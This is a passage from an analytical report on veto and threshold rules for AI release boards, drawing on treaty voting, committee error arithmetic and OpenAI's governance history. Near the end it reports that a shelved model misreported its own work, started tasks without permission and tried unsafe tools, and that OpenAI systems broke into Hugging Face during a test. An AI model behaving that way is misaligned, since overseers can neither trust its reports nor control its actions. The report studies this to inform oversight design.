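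The weapons convention's consensus rule later helped protect the stricter treaty. In 2011 the United States supported a new protocol that would have banned outright only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states objected, many of them because it would have given legal cover to weapons that their own treaty prohibited, and the proposal failed. Their veto also meant that some countries outside the 2008 treaty did not have to give up old stocks, as the protocol would have required.

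Consensus has also produced strict rules when powerful states had little to lose. In 1995 the convention's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies relied on them. The parties also adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, so Antena 3 is wrong to write that the convention has produced no new law in thirty years. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because several military powers already invest heavily in them.

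### Tightening the Montreal Protocol by vote

A treaty that states join voluntarily can still let them change some of its rules by vote. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can decide by a two-thirds vote to bring forward the cuts for chemicals the protocol already covers. Under a change agreed in 1990, the two-thirds must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The decision binds every party that stays in the protocol, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

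The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, a group of chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. They made both decisions by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, since a reluctant country knew that refusing to agree might not keep the old timetable in place. But the scientific evidence was also getting stronger and companies were developing substitutes, so the voting rule can't be the only reason the limits became stricter.

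### The ractopamine vote

Majority voting can also produce a laxer standard than consensus would. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets international food standards, tries to work by consensus but can vote if that fails. In July 2012 it voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle produce leaner meat. The United States wanted the limits, while the European Union and China, which banned the drug, opposed them. The commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

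Hovi and Sprinz's definition counts a new international limit as more ambitious than no limit, because it adds regulation. But opponents of the ractopamine limit had reason to see it as a weakening. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country's food laws are presumed acceptable if they conform to Codex standards, while a country that wants stricter laws must justify them scientifically. Before the vote, exporters had no international limit to cite when challenging a ractopamine ban. The new standard gave them one, although the EU and China kept their bans.

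A harmonised standard for AI could have a similar effect. If a majority adopted a lenient standard and the Commission accepted it, companies could more easily show that they complied with the law. A consumer organisation with a veto could prevent this weakening, even though the standard would be the committee's first on the subject.

| Decision | Default if nothing passed | Effect of letting one reluctant member block |
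|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | No negotiations | Weaker: Russia could remove "negotiate" |
| Cluster munitions, 2011 | The 2008 ban, for its members only | Stricter for members of the ban, but no new limits on outsiders |
| CFCs, 1990 and 1992 | The existing, slower cuts | Weaker: one country could have kept the old timetable |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | No international limit, and national bans harder to challenge | Stricter: the EU or China could have stopped the limits |

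A veto can make rules weaker or stricter, depending on whether its holder wants less or more protection than the default provides. Even a proposal to create a standard may lower protection if the standard mainly permits activities.

### The cost of leaving reluctant states out

A strict rule that the least willing states never join may achieve less than a weak rule that covers everyone. Suppose a consensus treaty would make every state destroy 10 per cent of its stock of a weapon, while a stricter treaty would make its members destroy all of theirs. If those members hold 30 per cent of the total stock, the stricter treaty removes three times as much as the consensus treaty would. If they hold only 5 per cent, it removes half as much. This calculation leaves out any influence on outsiders, who may come to see the weapon as unacceptable. That influence has limits, however, as the United States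 gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Outsiders can also weaken members' commitment to a strict treaty if members think they are giving up something an enemy has kept. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, draws a different lesson from Underdal's law. He recommends climate agreements with fewer members that include the most important countries. The landmine and cluster munition treaties did nearly the reverse, gathering many willing states without the largest military powers. Victor's approach reduces the number of possible vetoes, but it wouldn't have solved the problem in Geneva, because almost any list of the most important countries would include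 Russia and the United States.

The Montreal Protocol kept both strict rules and wide membership, partly because staying outside was expensive. Its parties restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and a fund helped developing countries pay to phase the chemicals out. Eventually every UN member state joined. States that wanted strict AI rules could similarly deny outsiders advanced chips or access to their markets. Those measures would work much better against a country that depends on imported chips than against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

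## Whether vetoes prevent dangerous approvals or block safe ones

Unlike the governments in Geneva, which wanted different things, the reviewers of an AI model may all want to release it if it is safe and stop it if it is dangerous. They may still disagree because their evidence is incomplete, and a review can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or reject a safe one. The value of a veto then depends on how many false approvals it prevents and how many false rejections it adds.

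### Five reviewers who are sometimes wrong

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations in which any one person can accept a project with organisations in which every level must approve it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees in which at least *k* of *n* members must approve. If each member independently approves with probability *p*, the committee approves with probability

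Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

Suppose, for illustration, that five reviewers each approve 20 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones. The last two columns of the table assume that the board reviews 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous.

| Approvals required | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved | Dangerous models released | Safe models refused |
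|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | almost 100% | 67 | 0 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 99.95% | 26 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 99.1% | 5.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.67% | 91.9% | 0.67 | 73 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% | 0.03 | 369 |

Giving every reviewer a veto almost eliminates false approvals, but the board then rejects two in five safe models. Most of the reduction in false approvals comes before unanimity is required. Raising the threshold from three approvals to four prevents about five false approvals and adds 66 false rejections, or 13 for each dangerous model stopped. Raising it from four to five prevents 0.64 false approvals and adds 295 false rejections, or about 460 for each dangerous model stopped.

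### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Sah and Stiglitz combine the share of bad projects and the relative harm of the two errors into one number, β. For a release board, β is the odds that a model is dangerous, multiplied by how many times worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to refuse a safe one. With the five reviewers' error rates, raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 approvals is worthwhile if β is greater than 4.5ᵏ × 0.125⁵⁻ᵏ. Requiring four approvals instead of three is therefore worthwhile if β is above 1.42, and requiring five instead of four is worthwhile if β is above 51.

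The next table uses these limits to give a range for each rule, showing how many times worse a false approval must be than a false rejection for that rule to be best.

| Share of dangerous models | Three of five | Four of five | All five | Approve nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.04–1.4 | 1.4–51 | 51–1,800 | over 1,800 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4–13 | 13–460 | 460–17,000 | over 17,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 4–140 | 140–5,100 | 5,100–180,000 | over 180,000 |

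If a false approval could cause irreversible mass harm, a ratio in the thousands is plausible and unanimity may be the right rule. For a model whose worst likely effect is a wave of fraud, requiring four approvals out of five would probably be better. The case for unanimity is weaker when dangerous models are rare, because most of the models a veto stops are safe.

Sah and Stiglitz's analysis has no equivalent of the last column, because they assume that some threshold makes the committee worth having. The column matters here because an argument from catastrophic harm can justify rejecting every model. If one model in ten is dangerous, about one in 17,000 of those that all five reviewers approve is dangerous. Somebody who considers a false approval more than 17,000 times as bad as a false rejection should not accept even a unanimous approval from this board.

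Adding reviewers can reduce both false approvals and false rejections. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and a false approval is 900 times as bad as a false rejection. A board of five should then require unanimity, but a board of ten should require only eight approvals. The larger board would approve fewer dangerous models (0.008 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent) and more safe ones (93 per cent instead of 59 per cent). Using an approximation for larger committees, Sah and Stiglitz find that the best threshold rises with the number of members, but by less than the number added. A charter that gives every new member a veto therefore raises the threshold by too much.

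Extra reviewers cost money and add work. If all five must approve, they can reduce both by reviewing in sequence and stopping at the first refusal. On average, 1.2 of the five would examine each dangerous model and 4.1 would examine each safe one. The decisions would be the same as a unanimous committee's, but reviews of safe models would take longer from start to finish.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

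These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another. Reviewers who read the same company report or run the same test will often make the same mistakes.

Suppose that for one model in ten, all five reviewers rely on the same test and so vote the same way. Each reviewer still approves 20 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones overall. If approval must be unanimous, they now approve 2.0 per cent of dangerous models, more than sixty times as many as before. If a majority of three is enough, they approve 7.2 per cent instead of 5.8. The veto loses most of its advantage because no reviewer has a reason to veto a dangerous model that the shared test misses.

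Unanimity is then never the best rule. It beats four out of five only when β is above 51, but approving nothing is already better once β is above 35. In such cases, requiring more votes based on the same test would not make approval safe enough, so the board needs a different test.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among AI systems used as reviewers. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers:

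- claims with evidence for or against them
- solutions to maths problems, half containing a planted error
- computer programs, 157 of the 357 containing a planted fault
- answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

Each language model judged every item four times, which produced 174,384 votes. A model's errors were almost perfectly correlated across repeated judgements of the same item, and taking a majority of three such votes barely helped. Openly available models from different families also made many of the same mistakes, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between their underlying judgements.

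When the correlation between reviewers is 0.6, enlarging the committee has limited value. Suppose each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time. In a simplified version of Li and Hai's analysis, even an infinitely large committee voting by majority would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one reviewer.

Shared errors can also change the best voting threshold. Li and Hai prove that, in their basic analysis, unanimity produces more false approvals as reviewers' errors on bad cases become more correlated. A unanimous yes can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote if reviewers agree more closely when they are wrong about bad cases than when they are right about good ones.

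They then used half the items to choose a threshold for each committee and the other half to test it. Their measure of loss, which weights the two errors by their seriousness, averaged 60.3 under majority voting. It fell to 52.5 when they chose the threshold using these weights and assumed independent errors, and to 50.8 when they allowed for correlated errors. The two methods gave different thresholds in 41 per cent of cases. Fitting the threshold to the weights therefore reduced loss more than modelling the correlations did, which helps boards that can't measure those correlations.

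The experiment used short tasks with known answers, and the language models did not discuss them. A release board's members can discuss their decisions, and the board rarely learns whether it was right to refuse a model. But if a company replaced five human reviewers with five copies of one AI system, it would get roughly as much independent review as one reviewer provides, even if its charter required unanimity.

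### Discounting one's own doubts

The screening arithmetic also assumes that reviewers vote according to their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer challenged this assumption in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), arguing that requiring unanimity to convict can lead jurors who think the defendant is innocent to vote guilty.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer, D, whose tests suggest that a model is dangerous. Under unanimity, D's vote changes the result only if the other four approve. If they vote honestly, all four have found the model safe. If one model in ten is dangerous to begin with, D's result multiplies the odds of danger by eight, but the four favourable results divide them by about 410. When D's vote matters, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore about 1 in 460. D should approve unless D thinks a false approval is at least 460 times as bad as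 a false rejection.

Unanimity also becomes better than a four-out-of-five rule at that ratio. Reviewers have no reason to vote against their evidence when unanimity best serves their shared aims. If the rule is too strict for those aims, they compensate by ignoring their doubts and voting to approve.

If everyone reasons like D, a yes vote is weaker evidence that a model is safe, so D can't ignore every doubt. If a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, then in equilibrium each reviewer approves about a third of the models that worry them.

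| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five, honest votes | 0.03% | 59% |
| All five, strategic votes | 1.9% | 70% |
| Four of five, honest votes | 0.67% | 92% |

When members vote strategically, requiring unanimity produces more of both errors than requiring four votes out of five. Under the four-vote rule, no member gains by voting dishonestly. Adding members to a board that requires unanimity raises its rate of false approvals towards 3.7 per cent, because each member relies more on the others. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in juries. As the jury grew, the chance of a wrongful conviction fell towards zero under rules that required a fixed, smaller share of the votes, but not under unanimity.

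Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey compared unanimity with majority voting in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). People in groups of three or six each received a private clue about which of two possibilities was true and then voted, some of them after a straw poll. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their clue pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their theory, the groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority voting.

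Inconsistent voting can explain the difference. The theory holds only if everyone balances their votes exactly, but real people sometimes vote no by mistake or on principle, and under unanimity one such vote is enough to acquit. The experiment supports the claim that reviewers may suppress their doubts, but not the claim that unanimity makes false approvals more common overall.

Discussion may reduce the problem. If D can show the others the test results before the vote, nobody has to guess what a yes means. The effect of the voting rule on discussion is less clear. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) cites research in which unanimity discourages people from sharing what they know, but in the paper's own analysis a veto can encourage honesty. A member who wants to stop a proposal for private reasons can veto it, whereas under majority voting that member would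 gain by inventing evidence against it.

The voting rule may also affect how hard reviewers look for evidence. A reviewer has less reason to spend another week on tests if they expect the others to decide the matter, as they might under majority voting, or expect somebody else to object, as they might under unanimity. According to Bouton and colleagues, earlier research found that unanimity is better than other rules at encouraging members to gather information only if each member's information is precise enough.

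### One mistaken member out of many

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider people who can each act alone. Suppose several scientists can each publish a dangerous result, and all want what is best for society. Whether it is published then depends on whoever most overestimates the benefits. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to publish when they shouldn't, even if nobody is unusually careless.

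When any one of several laboratories can release a capability on its own, the effect is the same as requiring only one approval. If five laboratories could each release the same dangerous capability and each judged it as well as one of the reviewers, at least one would release it 67 per cent of the time. A veto held by one laboratory's board would do little to prevent this, because the other four could still go ahead.

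The curse works in the opposite direction when any member can block. The result then depends on whoever most overestimates the danger.

| Members with a veto | Safe models refused if each member wrongly refuses 10% | Individual error rate needed to keep wrongful refusals at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.3% |

A large body with individual vetoes needs very accurate members. Otherwise it will refuse nearly everything, and companies will have good reason to leave or ignore it.

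A company whose model is refused can apply again. If the five reviewers judged each application afresh, unanimity would approve 93 per cent of safe models within three attempts and only 0.1 per cent of dangerous ones. A majority of three would approve 16 per cent of dangerous models within three attempts. Repeated applications therefore favour the stricter rule, as long as reviewers don't repeat their earlier mistakes. Reapplying won't help a safe model if one reviewer refuses it every time because of the same faulty test.

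Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, whether to start an initiative or to spoil one. They suggest sharing information, deferring to a group decision, or considering why nobody else has acted. A reviewer with a veto could similarly ask why the other four see no danger.

This is close to the reasoning that Feddersen and Pesendorfer warn about. Whether D should defer depends on what the others know. If all five have studied the same evidence and D is merely more worried, deferring is sensible. If D has found a way around the model's safeguards that nobody else has tried, the four approvals provide little evidence about it, and D should demonstrate the problem before anybody votes.

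### Separating a no vote from a veto

Under ordinary unanimity, D must either approve the model or block it alone. Bouton and colleagues propose letting members vote yes, vote no or use a veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it, so D can vote no to register a doubt without blocking the model alone.

The analysis covers two kinds of members. Some share the same aim and disagree only because they have different information. Others lose from the proposal whatever the facts are, so they always veto it. Members with the shared aim can therefore vote as if the second kind were absent, because their votes affect the outcome only if nobody else vetoes. They use an ordinary no to express doubt and veto only when one unfavourable finding is much more informative than a favourable one.

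Bouton and colleagues assume that the two possible states of the world are equally likely and the two errors equally bad. Under those assumptions and with the five reviewers' error rates, strategic voting under unanimity approves 5.6 per cent of dangerous models and 75 per cent of safe ones. Majority rule with vetoes approves 5.8 per cent of dangerous models and 99.1 per cent of safe ones, so it avoids nearly all the false rejections with hardly any more false approvals. They say that similar results hold for thresholds above a simple majority, which would suit a board that fears false approvals more than false rejections.

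The proposed rule is provably at least as likely as majority voting or unanimity to reach the right decision, provided members vote in the best way under each rule. Members lose nothing by switching to it from unanimity, because each keeps a veto, so they might agree to it more readily than to abolishing vetoes.

The outcome is less favourable if all members expect the others to use only yes and veto, because the committee then behaves as it would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this pattern unstable, because once a few doubtful members vote no, others gain by doing the same. They report that laboratory experiments in a companion paper strongly supported their rule.

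The EU adopted a similar rule for foreign policy in the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, which let a government abstain without blocking a unanimous decision, unless more than a third of the members abstained in this way. A government can therefore express ordinary disagreement by abstaining, and can still veto a decision by voting against it.

The theory's definition of a right decision limits its use for AI safety. Bouton and colleagues want a group to change the default only if the change harms none of its members. If one of the five reviewers works for a rival company and vetoes every release, then by their definition each veto correctly protects a minority, though the public might see only a company obstructing a competitor. Their result also assumes independent evidence, equally reliable members and no discussion before the vote. It therefore supports giving reviewers a milder way to object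 but doesn't settle who should also have a veto.

### Testing the objection again

A board could also let one member stop a release, but only if an independent test confirms the objection. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) illustrates this with a small simulation of three organisations that share a rule for accepting or rejecting items. Each has private records suggesting how to correct the rule, and O'Hare tried several ways of deciding which corrections to adopt.

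When two votes out of three were enough, a change that harmed one organisation passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. Organisations that wanted opposite corrections also got them adopted in turn, so the rule kept changing and ended up as whichever version was proposed last. Under unanimity, when some of the records contained errors, a mistaken organisation vetoed the right correction in 32 of 200 runs.

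Unanimity did not block every bad change. In one case, the three organisations had conflicting needs, and the only new limit they all accepted passed because one organisation had a gap in its records and so had no evidence to justify a veto. The limit made as many correct decisions wrong as it fixed. Vetoes also revealed private information. By making nine proposals and watching how another organisation voted, one participant estimated that organisation's private limit at 37, when the true value was 38.

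O'Hare then let a veto stand only if a test house remeasured the disputed cases. This resolved the conflicts, and the organisations had to disclose between 1 and 13 records. But the simulation used the true answer as the new measurement, so the test house could never be wrong. O'Hare acknowledges that the method therefore worked "by construction".

A simulation like this can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often it happens in real committees. The figure of 32 in 200 depends on the errors that O'Hare put into the records, and more runs would only make the figure more precise for those same invented conditions. This was also a pilot, separate from the paper's pre-registered tests, and O'Hare directs a company that may sell services based on the method he recommends. Under that method, a neutral body would test each change on cases that no participant chose, and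 nobody would vote. O'Hare knows of no application for which such a set of cases exists.

Suppose that, in the example of the five reviewers, any objection sends the model to an independent laboratory for a second test, which can also be wrong. The board refuses the model only if the laboratory confirms the danger. An ordinary laboratory is as accurate as one reviewer, while a very good one clears 2 per cent of dangerous models and reports a danger in 2 per cent of safe ones.

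| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five, no re-test | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| All five, no re-test | 0.03% | 59.0% |
| Objections need confirmation by an ordinary laboratory | 20.0% | 95.9% |
| The same, and three reviewers must approve | 1.2% | 95.1% |
| Objections need confirmation by a very good laboratory | 2.0% | 99.2% |
| The same, and three reviewers must approve | 0.15% | 98.3% |

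With an ordinary laboratory and no minimum number of approvals, the board approves more dangerous models than it would by simple majority. At least one reviewer objects to almost every dangerous model, so the laboratory in effect decides alone, and it misses one dangerous model in five. If the board also requires three approvals, the laboratory cannot overrule the reviewers when most of them are worried.

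The re-test must also be independent. If the laboratory repeats the test that misled the four reviewers who approved, it will probably make the same mistake and overrule D. D should be able to specify what the laboratory must try, and the company whose model is under review should not choose the laboratory.

Some objections can't be tested in this way. A laboratory can check whether a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon, but not whether a 1 per cent chance of serious misuse is acceptable. If vetoes need a laboratory's confirmation, a reviewer who accepts the 1 per cent estimate but finds the risk too high has only an ordinary vote.

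## Whether safety vetoes have held inside AI laboratories

A re-test or a better voting threshold helps only if a company brings its model to the reviewers before release and accepts their decision. AI laboratories have given several bodies some power over releases, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used that power against a company's leadership. The two best-known conflicts, both at OpenAI, are a test that reportedly bypassed a safety board and the dismissal of a chief executive who returned within five days.

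### Choices in designing a review board

Schuett and colleagues discuss, as one option, a board that can veto or delay a release. They see such a board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates the work of others. It can also do harm, because other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do so.

Much depends on who appoints the members. In 2019 Google chose eight people for an external advisory council, then closed it a week after announcing it because of protests over two of them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise make the first appointments. They also suggest that the board later choose its own new members, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. Removing a member, in their view, should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach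 of the code of conduct. Disagreement over a substantive decision should never count as such a reason.

Besides a workable majority and quorum, the board needs the right to call its own meetings. If it can meet at short notice only when the company asks, it can't respond to an emergency. Its members also need enough time for the work. Axon's police-technology board had only two official meetings a year, which would be far too few to review each new version of an AI model.

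It is hard for a review board to be both well informed and independent. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company works, but management can disband the board, and its members have little protection if they oppose a profitable release. An external board is more independent, but has to rely on public information and whatever the company shares. Schuett and colleagues suggest that board members could attend project meetings, build relationships with trusted employees and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They consider internal auditors and outside assurance firms the most objective sources of information.

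They expected few companies to accept a binding external board, because it would reduce the company's power. The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly match that expectation. Several bodies can influence a release, but their members are executives, directors or people who appoint directors.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a Deployment Safety Board with representatives of both companies. Each company needed the board's approval before deploying GPT-4 or any other model above a certain level of capability. Microsoft had its own access to OpenAI's models, so a body inside OpenAI could not have controlled every release.

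In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test and then did nothing to prevent a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

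The New Yorker returned to the case in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, Microsoft ignored both OpenAI and the board on which it was itself represented.

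Approval is a much weaker safeguard once a model has been released. Before the test, the board could keep people outside the companies from using the model simply by withholding approval. Once people in India were using it, the board would have had to make Microsoft withdraw it. Neither company has reported any penalty for the missing approval.

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what had happened. Windows Central reports a claim that Sam Altman, the chief executive, attended a board meeting without telling the other directors about the India test. It adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

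A second dispute concerned what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had told directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had cleared three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found it had cleared only one. Hagey also reported that Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought another model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer did not confirm this.

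These are journalists' accounts of private conversations, and the people involved may remember them differently. The accounts still point to a practical weakness, because the directors relied mainly on the chief executive to tell them whether a safety check had taken place. If the joint board had sent its decisions directly to every director, Toner would not have had to ask for proof.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

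OpenAI's non-profit board had stronger formal power than the Deployment Safety Board. The non-profit board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and investors had no vote on its decisions. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive.

| Date in November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Four directors dismiss Altman, saying that he was not "consistently candid" with them |
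| 19 | Talks about his return fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear as interim chief executive |
| 20 | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman and his colleagues; over 700 of about 770 employees threaten to follow him unless the directors resign |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman but quickly recanted, according to the Sun Journal. He, Toner and Tasha McCauley then lost their board seats. Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, only Adam D'Angelo remained.

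The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the computing power to continue the work and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could not run OpenAI without its staff, who therefore had a practical veto over Altman's dismissal.

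The crisis is imperfect evidence about safety vetoes. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the firm concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by citing the review's findings.

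Dismissal is the main threat behind a board's orders to its chief executive. If employees and investors can reverse a dismissal within days, the chief executive has less reason to obey an order to stop a release.

The directors also used their power drastically and explained their decision poorly. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation with few details. An order to delay one model for a month, supported by published test results, would harm staff much less and give them less reason to leave. The events of 2023 therefore suggest that a board should have milder powers than dismissal and use them early.

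Employees who want more caution have rarely had the same influence. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, both resigned in May 2024. Losing two people threatened the company far less than losing 700 would have, and OpenAI distributed their team's work among other groups.

### OpenAI's release approvals since 2023

A month after Altman's return, OpenAI published its plan to let the board reverse executives' safety decisions. According to a passage quoted by ETV Bharat, the Safety Advisory Group was to send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, so the directors would not have to rely on the chief executive to tell them about a warning.

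A review can still fail if the company sets the launch date first. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI compressed its safety tests into about a week, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal. A company representative said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. In that time, reviewers may have had to rely on incomplete evidence, whatever their formal powers.

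That month OpenAI also announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board. Altman was at first a member, so he would help oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, when the company made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns.

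The company's April 2025 framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. That person can also accept any risk that remains after safeguards. The board can reverse the decision or require a different course.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California then made the committee's power harder to remove. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. They agreed in October 2025, subject to conditions. Under the terms announced in Delaware, the safety committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

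| Person or body | Role in a release | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the risks and makes recommendations | None |
| Chief executive or delegate | Decides and accepts any remaining risk | Full |
| Company's board | Oversees management | Can reverse the decision |
| Foundation's safety committee | Reviews safety practices and major releases | Can halt the release |
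| Attorneys general | Oversee the conditions of the 2025 restructuring | Only indirect |

The committee's chair must be a director of the foundation but not of the company. The chair may attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. These conditions address two problems from 2022 and 2023, because the committee no longer depends on what one executive tells it, and outside officials have a reason to object if OpenAI weakens the committee.

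The committee, which had four members in late 2025, holds the veto as a group. If it decides by majority, a member who sees a serious danger needs the support of two others. Because leadership decides first, the model is released unless the committee acts before the release date.

It is also hard to judge how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until the company had certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public explanation could reveal how to misuse a model, but the committee could publish the number of delays without these details.

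In July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI isolated its test environments further and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part, according to Fortune (2026). In August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It extended the safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it paused further work on its models and introduced new safety practices, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports.

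These measures strengthened the safeguards, but the press accounts do not suggest that they gave anyone a new veto. On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use. The company thus responded to the Critical rating by setting stricter conditions for release rather than refusing to release the model.

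### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and to build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The model was better at writing and at completing long tasks without help, but in internal tests it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of The Wall Street Journal's report. It more often misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also started tasks without the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

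Explaining OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that a model has to stay within its limits without becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle. Astra had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work, according to a statement quoted in the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

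Press reports attribute the decision to the company. They mention no order from the foundation's safety committee and no reversal by the board, so management probably stopped the release itself. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended this. Executives may also have expected the committee to object if they went ahead, in which case its veto would have influenced the decision without being used, but there is no public evidence of this.

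Management also had its own reasons for caution. The company was already investigating the summer's incidents, and Altman had publicly called for slower development. The new model was more deceptive than the last and more likely to exceed its permissions, and releasing it could have been very damaging if it had caused another incident.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was inconvenient for OpenAI, since the news came a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But the company still planned to use the underlying model for further training and for later versions of GPT-6, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also remained available to customers.

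The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially valuable release. It is much weaker evidence that a veto would hold, because nobody is known to have wanted the release and been overruled. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the chief executive wanted to launch a model, the committee refused, and the company obeyed the committee.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case also shows a drawback of narrow triggers. The model's reported faults were deception and acting without permission. If reviewers could object only when a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the one for hacking, they might have had no grounds to stop it. Delaware's conditions give the safety committee power broad enough to cover such faults.

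### Sign-offs and the trust at Anthropic

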